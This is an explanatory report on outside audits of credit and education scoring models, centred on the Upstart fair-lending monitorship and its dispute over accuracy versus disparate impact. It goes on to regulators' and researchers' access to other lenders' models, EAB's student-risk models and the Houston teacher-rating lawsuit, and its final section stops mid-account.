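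Most candidate models either lost too much accuracy or failed to improve approvals. In the third report, Relman Colfax discussed two that remained, Model 2 and Model 4. It reported accuracy in points on Upstart's own error measure, where lower is better. The business figures below assume that the existing model predicts every borrower's behaviour correctly.

| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
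|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher, but apparently still below 0.90 | At least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Investors' annual rate of return | 0.45 percentage points lower | 1.27 percentage points lower |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either model would have directly brought it more revenue. The expected losses would have fallen on the banks and investors that supply the money, none of which had signed the agreement. They could have taken their money elsewhere, which would have hurt Upstart too.

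These losses are rough estimates and may well be too high, because they assume the existing model is right and count every difference in an alternative's predictions as a mistake. When the Monitor compared predictions with actual defaults on loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models, including the existing one, predicted too many defaults. Model 4 was the closest.

The Monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but before the analysis was complete, Upstart updated the model that Model 2 was meant to replace. So the Monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same method to its current model and to future updates. The parties then had to agree on a rule for every future model, and Upstart probably found that harder to accept than a single alternative with estimated benefits and drawbacks. The Monitor also never assessed whether Model 2 would have predicted risk less accurately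 for some groups, according to a footnote by Relman Colfax in the final report.

The terms of access caused part of the delay. The Monitor wrote that the safeguards for Upstart's confidential information were "cumbersome" and made testing much slower than it would have been for the company or a regulator.

### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

The disagreement was about what "meaningfully worse" means. The contract, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) published, did not settle this because the parties had asked for alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness", which could mean no loss or no important loss.

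Upstart measures accuracy by cross-validation. It divides its loan records into, say, five equal parts, called folds. It trains the model on four folds, measures the error on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been used once for testing. The error varies because some folds contain borrowers who are harder to predict, and Upstart averages the results across folds.

The Monitor measured the uncertainty of that average by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of folds. For Upstart's model, the standard error was 10 points, so the average on a fresh set of five folds would have a 68 percent chance of falling within 10 points of the reported figure and a 95 percent chance of falling within 20. The Monitor proposed to accept any alternative whose average error lay within the narrower range. Model 2, at 4.8 points,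 qualified. Model 4, at 15.3, fell between the two limits, so the Monitor would not have recommended it but did not rule it out entirely.

Upstart objected that this was the wrong comparison. It wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly, together with the uncertainty in that difference. Invented figures, chosen to match the 10 points and the 4.8, show why this matters:

| Fold | Error of existing model | Error of alternative | Difference |
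|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 475 | 5 |
| 2 | 490 | 494 | 4 |
| 3 | 500 | 506 | 6 |
| 4 | 510 | 515 | 5 |
| 5 | 530 | 534 | 4 |
| Average | 500 | 504.8 | 4.8 |

The Monitor's method gives the existing model a range of 490 to 510, and the alternative falls well inside it. But under Upstart's method, the alternative does worse on every fold, and the standard error of the difference is only about 0.4. The large variation between folds affects both models equally, so it can't be used to tell which is better. Upstart compares at least 15 such pairs of results when it considers an update, and it argued that the Monitor's approach was statistically unsound and would reduce accuracy unacceptably. It also argued that although some banks may tolerate a small loss of accuracy, its own business is selling accurate predictions to lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to risk.

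The Monitor replied that a difference can be statistically certain and still too small to matter. Whenever Upstart deploys a model, it accepts that the error may be 10 or 20 points above the average. Upstart could then hardly argue that an alternative model likely to perform within the same range could not serve its business. The Monitor compared this to "banding" in employment law, where courts have let employers treat slightly different test scores as equal.

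The Monitor also had some evidence that small differences fade in practice. It trained a baseline and an alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of five subsets. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because the test covered one quarter and used a simplified model. The Monitor had also used records up to 2021 to choose which variables to remove, so the alternative benefited from information about the later loans. The Monitor interpreted the result "with some caution".

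Comparing how well the models identified defaulters gave stronger support to Model 2, which matched the existing model at every level of risk. This suggests that much of Model 2's 4.8-point loss came from its predictions of prepayment. If so, the extra loans would not have gone to people more likely to default. Model 4's results were mixed, since it wrongly rejected fewer people who would repay but missed more who would default.

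Neither Upstart nor the Monitor could point to a legal decision about a comparable model. The official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's regulation refers to a business need that can "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with a less disparate impact. Some courts have required an "equally effective" alternative, a phrase the US housing department declined to adopt in its own 2013 rule. The Monitor thought a court would probably accept its approach but conceded that it might adopt Upstart's instead.

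Its main worry about Upstart's rule was that, in practice, a lender will rarely adopt an alternative model if any measurable loss of accuracy disqualifies it. Developers optimise a model for a particular measure of accuracy, so an alternative will usually score at least slightly worse on that measure. Even an elaborate testing programme then risks becoming "window-dressing". Stephen Hayes, who led Relman Colfax's team, made the same case in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*, arguing that lenders who expect half a percentage point on such a measure to decide their profits are "probably kidding" themselves. In the same article, Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, recalled the subprime mortgage crisis and saw no sign that bank regulators would tolerate less accurate predictions of default. Kareem Saleh, whose company FairPlay AI tests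 lending models for fairness, thought reasonable people could disagree.

Upstart's statistical argument was stronger. Comparing the models fold by fold is the more precise way to find out which is more accurate. The Monitor's range also shrinks as the number of folds grows, and a company should not be able to change its legal duties by testing its model more often. With 15 folds, the Monitor's figure fell from 10 points to about 5, which the Monitor considered probably too narrow because the additional folds were not independent. Model 2 still barely qualified.

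The Monitor, however, was asking whether the loss matters, which is the more relevant legal question. One way to judge this is by Upstart's own practice. It typically updates its model only if the average error improves by at least 1 point, so it also ignores very small differences, but 4.8 points is well above that threshold. The parties could have agreed on a maximum acceptable loss, in dollars or in points, and then used Upstart's precise comparison to see whether an alternative exceeded it. They discussed other approaches at length without agreeing on one.

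Upstart adopted nearly everything else, including the 0.90 threshold, a version of the Monitor's proxy tests, and the other conditions for accepting an alternative. It also proposed a special purpose credit program, a legally permitted scheme for disadvantaged groups. The program would have offered lower rates based partly on the applicant's neighbourhood. The Monitor and the two advocacy organisations decided they were not in a position to endorse or work on it.

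### What went unchecked

The monitorship did not cover marketing or servicing (the handling of a loan after the bank has made it). Marketing can distort the approval ratio, because a lender that advertises mainly to people likely to qualify may never receive applications from those it would have refused. Hoopes told American Banker that lenders have no obligation to attract a representative pool of applicants. The Monitor also took no view on whether the banks' own requirements, which kept some applicants out of its tests, were justified.

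The Monitor assumed the answer to the second legal question as well. It thought that predicting default and prepayment would probably count as a legitimate need, but did not ask Upstart to show that its model was necessary for this. The assumption favoured Upstart. Some scholars would allow lenders to rely only on creditworthiness, and on that view, predicting prepayment less accurately might not count against Model 2.

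The most surprising omission is that the Monitor did not try to measure the effect of Upstart's earlier changes to its use of education data. The Monitor wrote that it did not know whether its results would have been different before those changes. We therefore cannot tell from the monitorship whether the complaint that led to it was correct.

The Monitor also had no repayment records for rejected applicants, so it could not count those who would have been profitable customers, and its estimates of what Models 2 and 4 would cost leave out the income from them. Upstart could not have supplied these records because they did not exist, although a lender could create some by approving a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects.

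The proxy tests covered variables one at a time or as a whole set, but Upstart's model also combines variables internally. Two facts that reveal little about race separately may reveal a good deal together. The Monitor could not tell whether the model had formed such a combination, so it declined to rule out proxies and suggested that Upstart keep weighing the benefits of its complex model against those of one that is easier to interpret. The search for alternative models covered only different selections of variables and different settings, so it could have missed a better model of another design.

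Upstart said it had developed a more efficient search based on adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and feeds them back during training. Relman Colfax received only a summary and did not validate the details, because the parties had reached their impasse and the monitorship was ending. Citing the technique's operating costs, Upstart planned to use it to reduce disparate impact only when the approval ratio fell below 0.80, and would normally use a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90. The Monitor recommended using the new technique whenever the ratio fell below 0.90, if it worked. Hoopes later said that Upstart had made its model fairer without any loss of accuracy, but the public record of the monitorship contains no outside confirmation of this.

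Upstart's best-known figures also come only from Upstart. In a comment to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, Hoopes wrote that in 2023 the company's model approved 116 percent more Black applicants than a traditional model would, and 101 percent more applicants overall. Even if these figures are accurate, Black applicants could still be approved much less often than applicants overall. For example, if the traditional model approved 20 percent of all applicants and 12 percent of Black applicants, Upstart's would approve about 40 and 26 percent. Black applicants' approval rate would rise only from 60 to 64 percent of the overall rate, well below the 90 percent that the Monitor looked for in its comparison with white applicants.

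## What have regulators and researchers obtained from other lenders?

Relman Colfax and its consultants could examine Upstart's model because two advocacy organisations had negotiated a contract with the company. Other outsiders have relied on a regulator's promise, letters from senators, an act of Congress, a state's investigative powers or companies' consent. How they got access largely determined who ran the tests.

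| Examination | Basis of access | Who ran the tests | What stayed closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-action letter to Upstart, 2017–2022 | A promise not to take action | Upstart | The test plan, to the public |
| Senate inquiry, 2020 | Written requests | The companies, if anyone | Models and applicant records |
| Federal Reserve study, 2007 | An act of Congress | The Federal Reserve | Commercial scoring formulas and lenders' decisions |
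| Apple Card investigation, 2019–2021 | State powers over a bank | The state regulator | Applicant data, to the public |
| Earnest settlement, 2025 | State consumer protection powers | In future, Earnest | Models and data, to the public |
| FinRegLab and Stanford study, 2022 | Companies' consent | The researchers | The code of the companies' tools |

### The no-action letter to Upstart

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave Upstart its first no-action letter in September 2017 and a second in November 2020. In the second, CFPB (2020), the Bureau agreed that for 36 months it would not bring a discrimination case over Upstart's use of the model described in its application. In return, Upstart had to warn the Bureau before making significant changes, provide technical and performance reports, and test the model for adverse impact and for accuracy by group. It also had to look for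 less discriminatory alternatives, compare its model with others on access to credit, and give the Bureau the code that ran these tests and comparisons. The published conditions gave the Bureau a right to this testing code but not to the lending model's code, although it kept its ordinary powers to demand information.

In its application for the second letter, Upstart (2020) reported that under the first, its model had approved 44 percent more applicants in 2019 than a traditional model would have, at annual rates 4.79 percentage points lower. It also reported approving 105 percent more among people with middling credit scores, from 620 to 660. Upstart had built the traditional model itself, approximating the variables in simple lending rules. Staff for the senators then investigating the company objected to this method in the U.S. Senate's *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*.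 They wanted Upstart to compare Black and Hispanic applicants with similarly situated white applicants instead.

The Bureau had also published some of Upstart's earlier figures. Reg Report's *Bureau asserts use of 'alternative data' by one firm reaped benefits* (2019) quotes the Bureau's statement that the results for minority, female and older applicants showed "no disparities that require further fair lending analysis" under the compliance plan. In November 2021, the Monitor reported that Upstart's approvals of Black applicants fell below its threshold. The model had changed since the earlier finding, so both findings may be right. But the plan was confidential, so outsiders could not see how large a disparity had to be to require further analysis.

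The arrangement ended over a model update. According to CFPB (2022), Upstart told the Bureau on 13 April 2022 that it intended to add a significant number of new variables. The Bureau asked for more time to review them. Upstart instead applied to shorten the letter's term from 36 months to 18, so that it would expire on 30 May. The Bureau ended the letter in June, nearly five years after the first one. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) quotes the Bureau's explanation that it had "not performed the analysis necessary" to conclude whether the model complied with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

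The Bureau added that a proper review would take more time and resources, and it agreed with Upstart that this would prevent quick changes to the model. The Monitor had the same difficulty when Upstart replaced a model during the Monitor's analysis. The Monitor's contract continued after the update, but Upstart could leave the no-action letter when the Bureau's review became inconvenient. Leaving also had little downside for Upstart. It lost its future protection, but the Bureau had promised in most circumstances not to pursue it for what it had done while the letter was in force.

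### What six companies told the senators

In February 2020, Senator Sherrod Brown and four colleagues wrote to five lenders and to Measure One, which sells a credit scoring model. They asked how each company used educational data, how it tested for discrimination, and how approval rates and interest rates differed between types of college. The senators did not issue subpoenas, and they did not ask for applicants' records or access to a model.

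The lenders' answers were uneven. Climb Credit, which lends to students on vocational courses, estimated each applicant's income after the course and used that estimate to decide whether to lend. It had never tested for disparate impact and told the senators it believed such testing "would be unwarranted". Measure One avoided data on an applicant's college or major because these could stand in for protected traits. Upstart disclosed that it grouped colleges by test scores, which the advocates later used in their complaint.

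Earnest, a student lender, sent the most useful figures. They cover applications to refinance student loans from April 2019 to January 2020:

| Applicant's college | Approved | Median interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Enrols a significant percentage of minority students | 64.2% | 4.91% |
| Does not | 73.5% | 4.83% |
| Community college | 48.0% | 5.21% |
| Not a community college | 73.9% | 4.83% |

Dividing 64.2 by 73.5 gives 0.87, which would have been below the Monitor's threshold if the groups had been defined by race. But these are groups of colleges, and each contains students of every race. Earnest attributed the differences in approval to applicants' incomes and credit profiles. That may be correct, but the senators would have needed records of individual applicants to check it.

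The senators' staff published the companies' letters with their findings, so anyone can read Earnest's figures, whereas the Monitor could not publish any of its test results. The staff also recommended that the CFPB terminate Upstart's no-action letter and refuse to renew it, but the Bureau issued a second one later that year.

### A study ordered by Congress

Congress had much more leverage when it legislated. In a 2003 law, it ordered the Federal Reserve Board to study how credit scores affect different groups, and the Board published its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* in 2007. The Board obtained the anonymised credit records of about 300,000 people from TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, with two commercial scores for each person and data on how they handled their debts over the 18 months after they were scored. The records did not show race, so the Board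 arranged for the Social Security Administration to match them with the race, sex and date of birth that people gave when applying for a Social Security number. The Monitor, by contrast, had to estimate Upstart applicants' race from their surnames and addresses.

The Board converted the scores to percentile ranks. On one of the commercial scores, non-Hispanic white people averaged about 54, Hispanic people 38 and Black people 26. When the Board compared people with equal scores, it found that Black borrowers fell behind on their debts more often than their scores predicted, and recent immigrants less often. The score therefore did not overstate the risk of lending to Black borrowers as a group, but it understated the creditworthiness of many immigrants, whose American credit histories were short.

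The companies' formulas were secret, so the Board had to build its own model to look for proxies, starting from 312 variables that TransUnion had calculated from the credit records. It then refitted the model in ways that removed any advantage a variable gained from standing in for race, for example by training it only on white borrowers. The scores hardly changed, and the Board concluded that the variables were not acting as proxies for race. It did find that variables on the length of a person's credit history partly stood in for age. The Monitor suspected the same of some of Upstart's variables 14 years later.

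This is probably the best evidence on race and American credit scores that any outsider has obtained. But it covers only the scores, and the Board had no records of lenders' decisions to approve or refuse credit. The Board's findings on proxies apply to the model it built, which could differ from the commercial ones.

### State investigations of Apple Card and Earnest

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times the credit limit it gave his wife, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs issued the card and decided who received credit. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks in the state, could investigate without Goldman's agreement. It obtained internal documents, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed the bank's underwriting data on nearly 400,000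 New York applicants. In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the Department found no unlawful discrimination against women and concluded that men and women with similar credit characteristics had generally received similar results. Spouses who share their finances can still have very different credit histories, for instance when one is only an authorised user of the other's card.

The Department's access was excellent, and its finding is good evidence that the bank did not treat women differently because of their sex. The finding is weaker evidence on disparate impact, because the Department compared people with similar credit characteristics, an adjustment the Monitor had avoided. If women have shorter credit histories because their husbands' names were on the accounts, comparing men and women with equal histories will not detect the effect. The Department also criticised poor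 customer service and a lack of transparency, because many applicants had not understood why they were refused or given a low limit.

Five years after Earnest answered the senators, the Massachusetts Attorney General reached the opposite conclusion about the company. The Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) accuses Earnest of failing to reduce the risk that its models would harm non-white and non-citizen consumers. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025), Earnest assessed applicants in three stages and used "knockout rules". These rules automatically reject an applicant, however good the rest of the application is, and one of them concerned immigration status.

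The Attorney General also objected to Earnest's use of the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. The senators' staff noted that the CFPB had warned in 2012 that the rate could disadvantage minority students, and that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had taken action against Sallie Mae Bank over it in 2014.

The National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations* reports that the Attorney General alleged Earnest had failed to test its models for fair lending risks. In 2020 Earnest had told the senators that it had "extensive processes" for compliance and that its staff monitored decisions through "transactional testing". The two accounts could both be true, because a company can check individual decisions for mistakes without measuring how a model affects whole groups. Someone reading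 only Earnest's letter could easily miss the difference.

Earnest paid $2.5 million in the settlement, and no court decided whether the allegations were true. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) reports that the settlement requires Earnest to maintain a detailed governance structure for its models. The company must test the models for unfair disparities, keep written controls and report on its compliance to the Attorney General. Here too, the lender is responsible for the testing, but Earnest can't end the arrangement because a review is slow, whereas Upstart could under the no-action letter.

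### Testing the tools that explain a model

A lender must usually give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. If its model is complex, the lender may buy a second product, which may also be proprietary, to work out those reasons. FinRegLab, a research organisation in Washington, and the Stanford economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested such products in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). Seven companies took part voluntarily. The researchers trained several credit models, some simple and some complex, and asked the companies to apply their tools to these models.

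Because the researchers had built the models, they could check the tools' explanations. If a tool reported that an application failed mainly because of high card balances and a recent missed payment, for example, they could change those two facts, run the model again and see whether the predicted risk fell more than when they changed other facts. Some tools reliably identified the important variables, even in complex models, but quality varied and no tool was best at everything. The researchers also compared methods of finding less discriminatory alternatives. Removing a few suspect variables tended to reduce accuracy and do little for fairness, while automated searches over many possible models found better combinations of the two.

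The companies did not share their code, but this hardly limited the study, because an examiner can check a tool's answers against a model whose workings the examiner knows. The results may make such tools look better than they usually are, since companies with weak products had little reason to volunteer. The results also can't show whether any particular lender uses these tools well.

### How a bank checks a model it cannot open

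Most lenders that license a model never receive its code. US bank supervisors addressed this in their 2011 model risk guidance, SR 11-7. They expected a bank to obtain evidence from the vendor about how it had developed and tested the model, to rely more on the bank's own tests when it could not see the code, and to have a plan in case the vendor withdrew the model.

On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7. They also withdrew a 1997 examination guide to credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), recognizes that a bank might not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. The bank should still understand the model's design, underlying data and performance, and keep comparing the model's predictions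 with actual outcomes. The bank's own staff or an outside party may do this work.

A bank can check a licensed model against its own borrowers' repayment records. If the model gives 2,000 borrowers a default risk of 6 percent, the bank should expect about 120 defaults. If 170 default, the excess is far too large to be chance, and the model underestimates risk for this bank's customers. The bank can also compare the model with a simple one it builds itself, or change one fact in an application to see whether the score moves in a sensible direction. If the vendor will not correct the error, the bank can adjust the scores, for example by treating 6 percent as 8.5 percent.

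All this protects the bank rather than the applicant. The regulators define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and a model that predicts default accurately can still lead a bank to refuse one group far more often than another. To find such disparities, a bank has to test for them separately, and it can't retrain a vendor's model to see whether a fairer version would work.

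The new guidance also puts less pressure on banks, and through them on vendors. The regulators consider it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller banks are probably more likely to buy a model than to build one. They state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism" unless poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They exclude generative and agentic AI because they consider it too new and fast-changing, so the guidance gives banks no specific method for checking a frontier model.

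### Fair lending law after July 2026

The regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act recognised disparate impact for nearly fifty years. The CFPB proposed removing it in November 2025 and adopted the proposal unchanged on 22 April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the Bureau had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement before it adopted the rule.

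Under the new rule, a neutral criterion breaches the Act only if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people because of that trait. The Bureau argues that the best reading of the Act covers only intentional discrimination. The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit program.

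Two non-profit organisations and two companies that test lenders' models sued in May 2026. The companies are BLDS, which had worked on the Upstart monitorship, and SolasAI, which took part in the FinRegLab study. They argue in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that Congress modelled the Act on employment law that already covered discriminatory effects, and that it rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the Bureau.

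Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to continue their testing because disparate impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. But the Fair Housing Act does not cover most of the unsecured personal loans for which banks use Upstart's model. For those loans, a lender's exposure now depends largely on where its borrowers live and how active their state's attorney general is.

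The plaintiffs say the change is already reducing demand for audits. Some clients of BLDS and SolasAI have cut their spending, other companies paused negotiations with SolasAI before the rule was final, and SolasAI had to delay raising capital. The plaintiffs have money at stake and must show harm in order to sue, but their allegations are plausible. Under the old rule, a lender that measured a gap and searched for an alternative was preparing its defence. The plaintiffs also say the Bureau now regards efforts to reduce disparate impact as encouraging disparate treatment, so a lender may worry that the search will count against it.

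But the new rule also makes admitting an auditor less risky for a lender, because fewer people can sue over a racial gap that the auditor reports. This probably matters less than the lost incentive, because a lender can avoid the risk altogether by not commissioning the report. In 2020 the advocates offered not to sue Upstart under the federal discrimination laws, and in return Upstart opened its model and paid for the audit. The same offer would be worth much less to a lender while the new rule stands.

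## What have outsiders learned about vendors' models in schools and colleges?

The best-known outside examinations of vendors' models in American education were done without an agreement like Upstart's, though some vendors may have given independent auditors access in confidence. Journalists at The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that investigates technology, used public records laws to study a student-risk model built by the company EAB. In Houston, teachers sued their school district over a model that the software company SAS used to rate their work. Neither group had a contract that promised them data, repeated tests or a say in later versions of the model, so they had to work with what public bodies held or what the lawsuit brought out. The state runs Wisconsin's dropout model, the subject of Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm*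 (2023), so that case had no vendor that could refuse access.

### The requests to universities

EAB's software, Navigate, helps college advisers decide which students need attention. It rates each student's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high, and a function called Major Explorer shows how the risk might fall if the student chose a different subject. EAB trains a separate model for each college on two to ten or more years of its records, according to Todd Feathers, the reporter who carried out the investigation.

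A private company does not have to answer a public records request, but a state university usually does, and the universities' copies of Navigate contained the scores. In October 2020, Feathers filed a request with Rutgers, *EAB risk score reports (Rutgers University)* (2020), for its students' risk scores, totalled by race, gender, major and grades. He also asked for any technical report on the university's model and on how it performed for different demographic groups. He did not ask for names, and he attached instructions for compiling the totals in EAB's system.

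Not all the universities cooperated. Feathers asked Rutgers to reply within seven business days, but Rutgers extended the deadline six times, into December, citing the pandemic. The University of Vermont replied that the record did not exist and that state law did not require it to create one. In *University of Vermont EAB data request*, Feathers answered that the tool could produce the figures. Both statements could be true, because totals by race do not exist until someone runs the query.

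The Markup eventually obtained aggregate scores from four large public universities: Texas A&M, Houston, Massachusetts Amherst and Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Unlike the Monitor, it could publish whatever it received. But the Monitor could ask for new data when a result was puzzling, while a journalist had to file another request and wait.

### Race in the scores

Navigate rated Black students high risk at two to four times the rate of white students, according to The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops "Race" from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation*. At one university, Black women were 2.8 times as likely as white women to receive the label, and Black men 3.9 times as likely as white men. (The blog post *Schools keep using algorithms they don't understand* (2021) quotes these two figures from the original article.)

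The models at nearly all the universities The Markup examined used race as an input, and EAB listed it as a "high impact predictor" at several of them. A lender that used race to score applicants would almost certainly break the law. The Monitor had to search Upstart's variables for proxies for race, whereas EAB named race in its reports to clients.

The gap in ratings alone does not show that the model is wrong about Black students. Suppose a college has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white students, and the model labels 300 of the Black students and 100 of the white students high risk. If 150 of the labelled Black students and 50 of the labelled white students later drop out, the label means a 50 percent chance of dropping out for both groups. If only 90 of the labelled Black students drop out, the label means a 30 percent chance for Black students but still 50 percent for white students, so the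 model exaggerates the risk for Black students. In both cases, Black students are three times as likely to be labelled high risk. The Markup had totals of scores rather than individual students' scores and outcomes, so it could not tell which case was closer to the truth.

The harm also depends on what advisers do with a rating. In lending, an applicant with a high predicted risk pays more or is refused the loan. In a college, a high-risk rating may lead to free tutoring or to advice to give up chemistry. Faculty members told Feathers that the software encouraged them to steer high-risk students into "easier" majors, particularly away from maths and science. In The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021), Julia Angwin, then its editor-in-chief, conceded that the disparity would perhaps be less concerning if colleges used the scores only to offer support.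 In that case, the worse mistake would be to miss a student who needed help.

### What EAB told the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee

One of the documents that became public is EAB's *Student Success Predictive Model Report* (2020), written for the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It describes a model that estimates how likely a student is to return for the next term or graduate before then. EAB trained it on data on degree-seeking students who entered the university between August 2006 and September 2018.

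EAB used a conventional method. It fitted several logistic regressions, each for students at a different stage: before enrolment, on the first day, and with up to 60, 61 to 120, or more than 120 credits. The regressions are "penalized", which means that training discourages large weights so that the models rely less on chance patterns in the records.

For each stage, EAB lists every predictor by name. It calls a predictor "high impact" if it accounts for more than 5 percent of the variation in students' scores at that stage. Race or ethnicity is high impact for students who have not yet enrolled and for those on their first day. It is also a predictor in the other three regressions, but college grades and credits have more weight there. The model therefore relies on race most when the university knows least about the student, which is also when many students are choosing a major.

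The list does not give the size or direction of any predictor's effect. Race might account for 6 percent of the variation among new students or for several times as much. This may explain why the university told The Markup that it was not aware of exactly how EAB's algorithm weighed race, even though EAB had named race as a high-impact predictor in its report months earlier.

Some of the predictors are simple facts, such as a student's high school grades. Others are "composite attributes" that EAB calculates from the records and whose details are proprietary. One predictor, Estimated Skills, comes from patterns in students' grades across different courses, such as doing well in maths but badly in writing. EAB explains the idea but not the calculation, so the university could not have reproduced a student's score.

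EAB tested the model on past students whom it had kept out of the training. It supposed that advisers could contact only some of the students and asked how many of those who later left would be among them:

| Share of all students contacted | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers found by EAB's model | 14% | 25% | 47% | 75% |
| Leavers found by grade average alone | 9% | 16% | 35% | 63% |
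| Leavers found by choosing at random | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Leavers found by a perfect model | 20% | 40% | 98% | 100% |

In the last row, contacting 5 percent of students could at best reach 20 percent of the leavers, which means that about a quarter of all students left. At a college of 10,000, that is roughly 2,500 people. Advisers who contacted the 2,500 students with the worst scores would reach nearly 1,200 of the leavers, compared with fewer than 900 if they used grades alone. That is a real improvement, but slightly more than half of the students they contacted would have come back anyway.

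This is good enough for deciding whom to email first. It is much weaker support for EAB's claim that advisers may use the model "with confidence" to assess individual students, and weaker still for advice about majors. One predictor is the average success of students in the same major, so a student's score can rise when the student switches to a subject where more people succeed, even if switching would not help that student. EAB warns that including a variable in the list "does not imply a causal effect", and the tests in its report measure only how well the model predicts who will leave.

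EAB also reported accuracy separately for students with different numbers of credits, for transfer students, and for students with middling and high grades. It gave no results by race or gender, though the model uses both as inputs. In undated advice to colleges on its website, EAB recommends tracking how a model performs for different demographic groups.

### What the records could not settle

The Markup obtained documents and totals showing that EAB's models used race and that Black students received far more high-risk ratings. Answering several other questions would have required kinds of access that a records request did not provide.

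| Question | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|
| Does a high-risk rating mean the same for Black and white students? | Each student's score and race, and whether the student left |
| How would the ratings change without race? | Permission to retrain the model, or EAB's own comparison |
| Do the proprietary variables stand in for race? | Their values for each student |
| Do advisers steer Black students out of science? | Records of advice and of changes of major |

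The effect of removing race from a model is hard to predict. Iris Palmer, who studies such systems at the think tank New America, told The Markup that this would not necessarily make things better, because a model can infer race from a combination such as postcode, high school and family income. *Testing AI fairness in predicting college dropout rate* (Fleischman, 2021) reports that a large audit of a college system found no evidence that removing protected traits made predictions fairer or more accurate.

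Vendors' models may also be less accurate for students from racial minorities. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, 2023) found this pattern in models of college success. According to Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, the researchers built those models themselves and trained them on a national survey. The finding is a reason to ask EAB for error rates by race, but it doesn't establish those rates for a model trained on one university's records.

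### How EAB and its clients responded

Ed Venit, an EAB executive, told Feathers that each university decides which variables to use. He said EAB offers race as an option to highlight disparities and "prod schools to take action to break the pattern". After the story appeared, a spokesman said EAB was reviewing with its clients the use of demographic data.

Venit's argument would be more persuasive if the clients had known what they were choosing. Texas A&M, Massachusetts Amherst and Wisconsin–Milwaukee all said they did not know exactly how EAB's algorithms weighed race, and administrators at Texas A&M had not known that the model used race at all. EAB says it sends each client a new report on accuracy and variables whenever it updates a model. If Texas A&M received one, the information did not reach those administrators. The Markup also found that the faculty and advisers who saw the scores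 had rarely, if ever, learned how EAB calculated them or how to interpret them.

Texas A&M made the clearest change, announcing that it would remove the risk scores from advisers' dashboards and asking EAB for new models without race. Removing the scores probably mattered more, because advisers can't be influenced by scores they don't see, while a model without race may still produce much the same scores. At Massachusetts Amherst, one professor found that some users could no longer see the scores but another still could, and the university would not say whether it had changed anything. The University of Houston did not change its system. Wisconsin–Milwaukee and three other universities named in the original story did not answer The Markup's questions.

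The Markup's only remedy was publicity, which had mixed results. Unlike the Monitor, it had no contract that obliged anyone to respond, and no right to test the new models Texas A&M had requested.

### The Houston teachers' lawsuit

A dispute in Houston shows that a court can give outsiders more leverage than a newspaper can. From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers with SAS's Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS). EVAAS estimates how much a teacher has contributed to students' test scores by comparing the students' growth with the state average for the same grade or course. Unlike Navigate, it does not predict individual students' risk of failure.

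The district then divided the result by its standard error to obtain the Teacher Gain Index:

Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score / standard error

An index between −1 and 1 meant that the teacher did not detectably differ from the average. A teacher with an index below −1 was rated "below", and one with an index below −2 was rated "well below". For example, a teacher with a score of −3.98 and a standard error of 2 would have an index of −1.99 and be rated "below". A teacher with a score of −4.02 and the same standard error would have an index of −2.01 and be rated "well below", although the difference between the two scores is far too small to mean anything.

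The district set a goal of retaining no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it assessed principals partly on whether the district met this goal. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. They argued that the district was violating teachers' constitutional right to due process by threatening their jobs based on scores that nobody could check.

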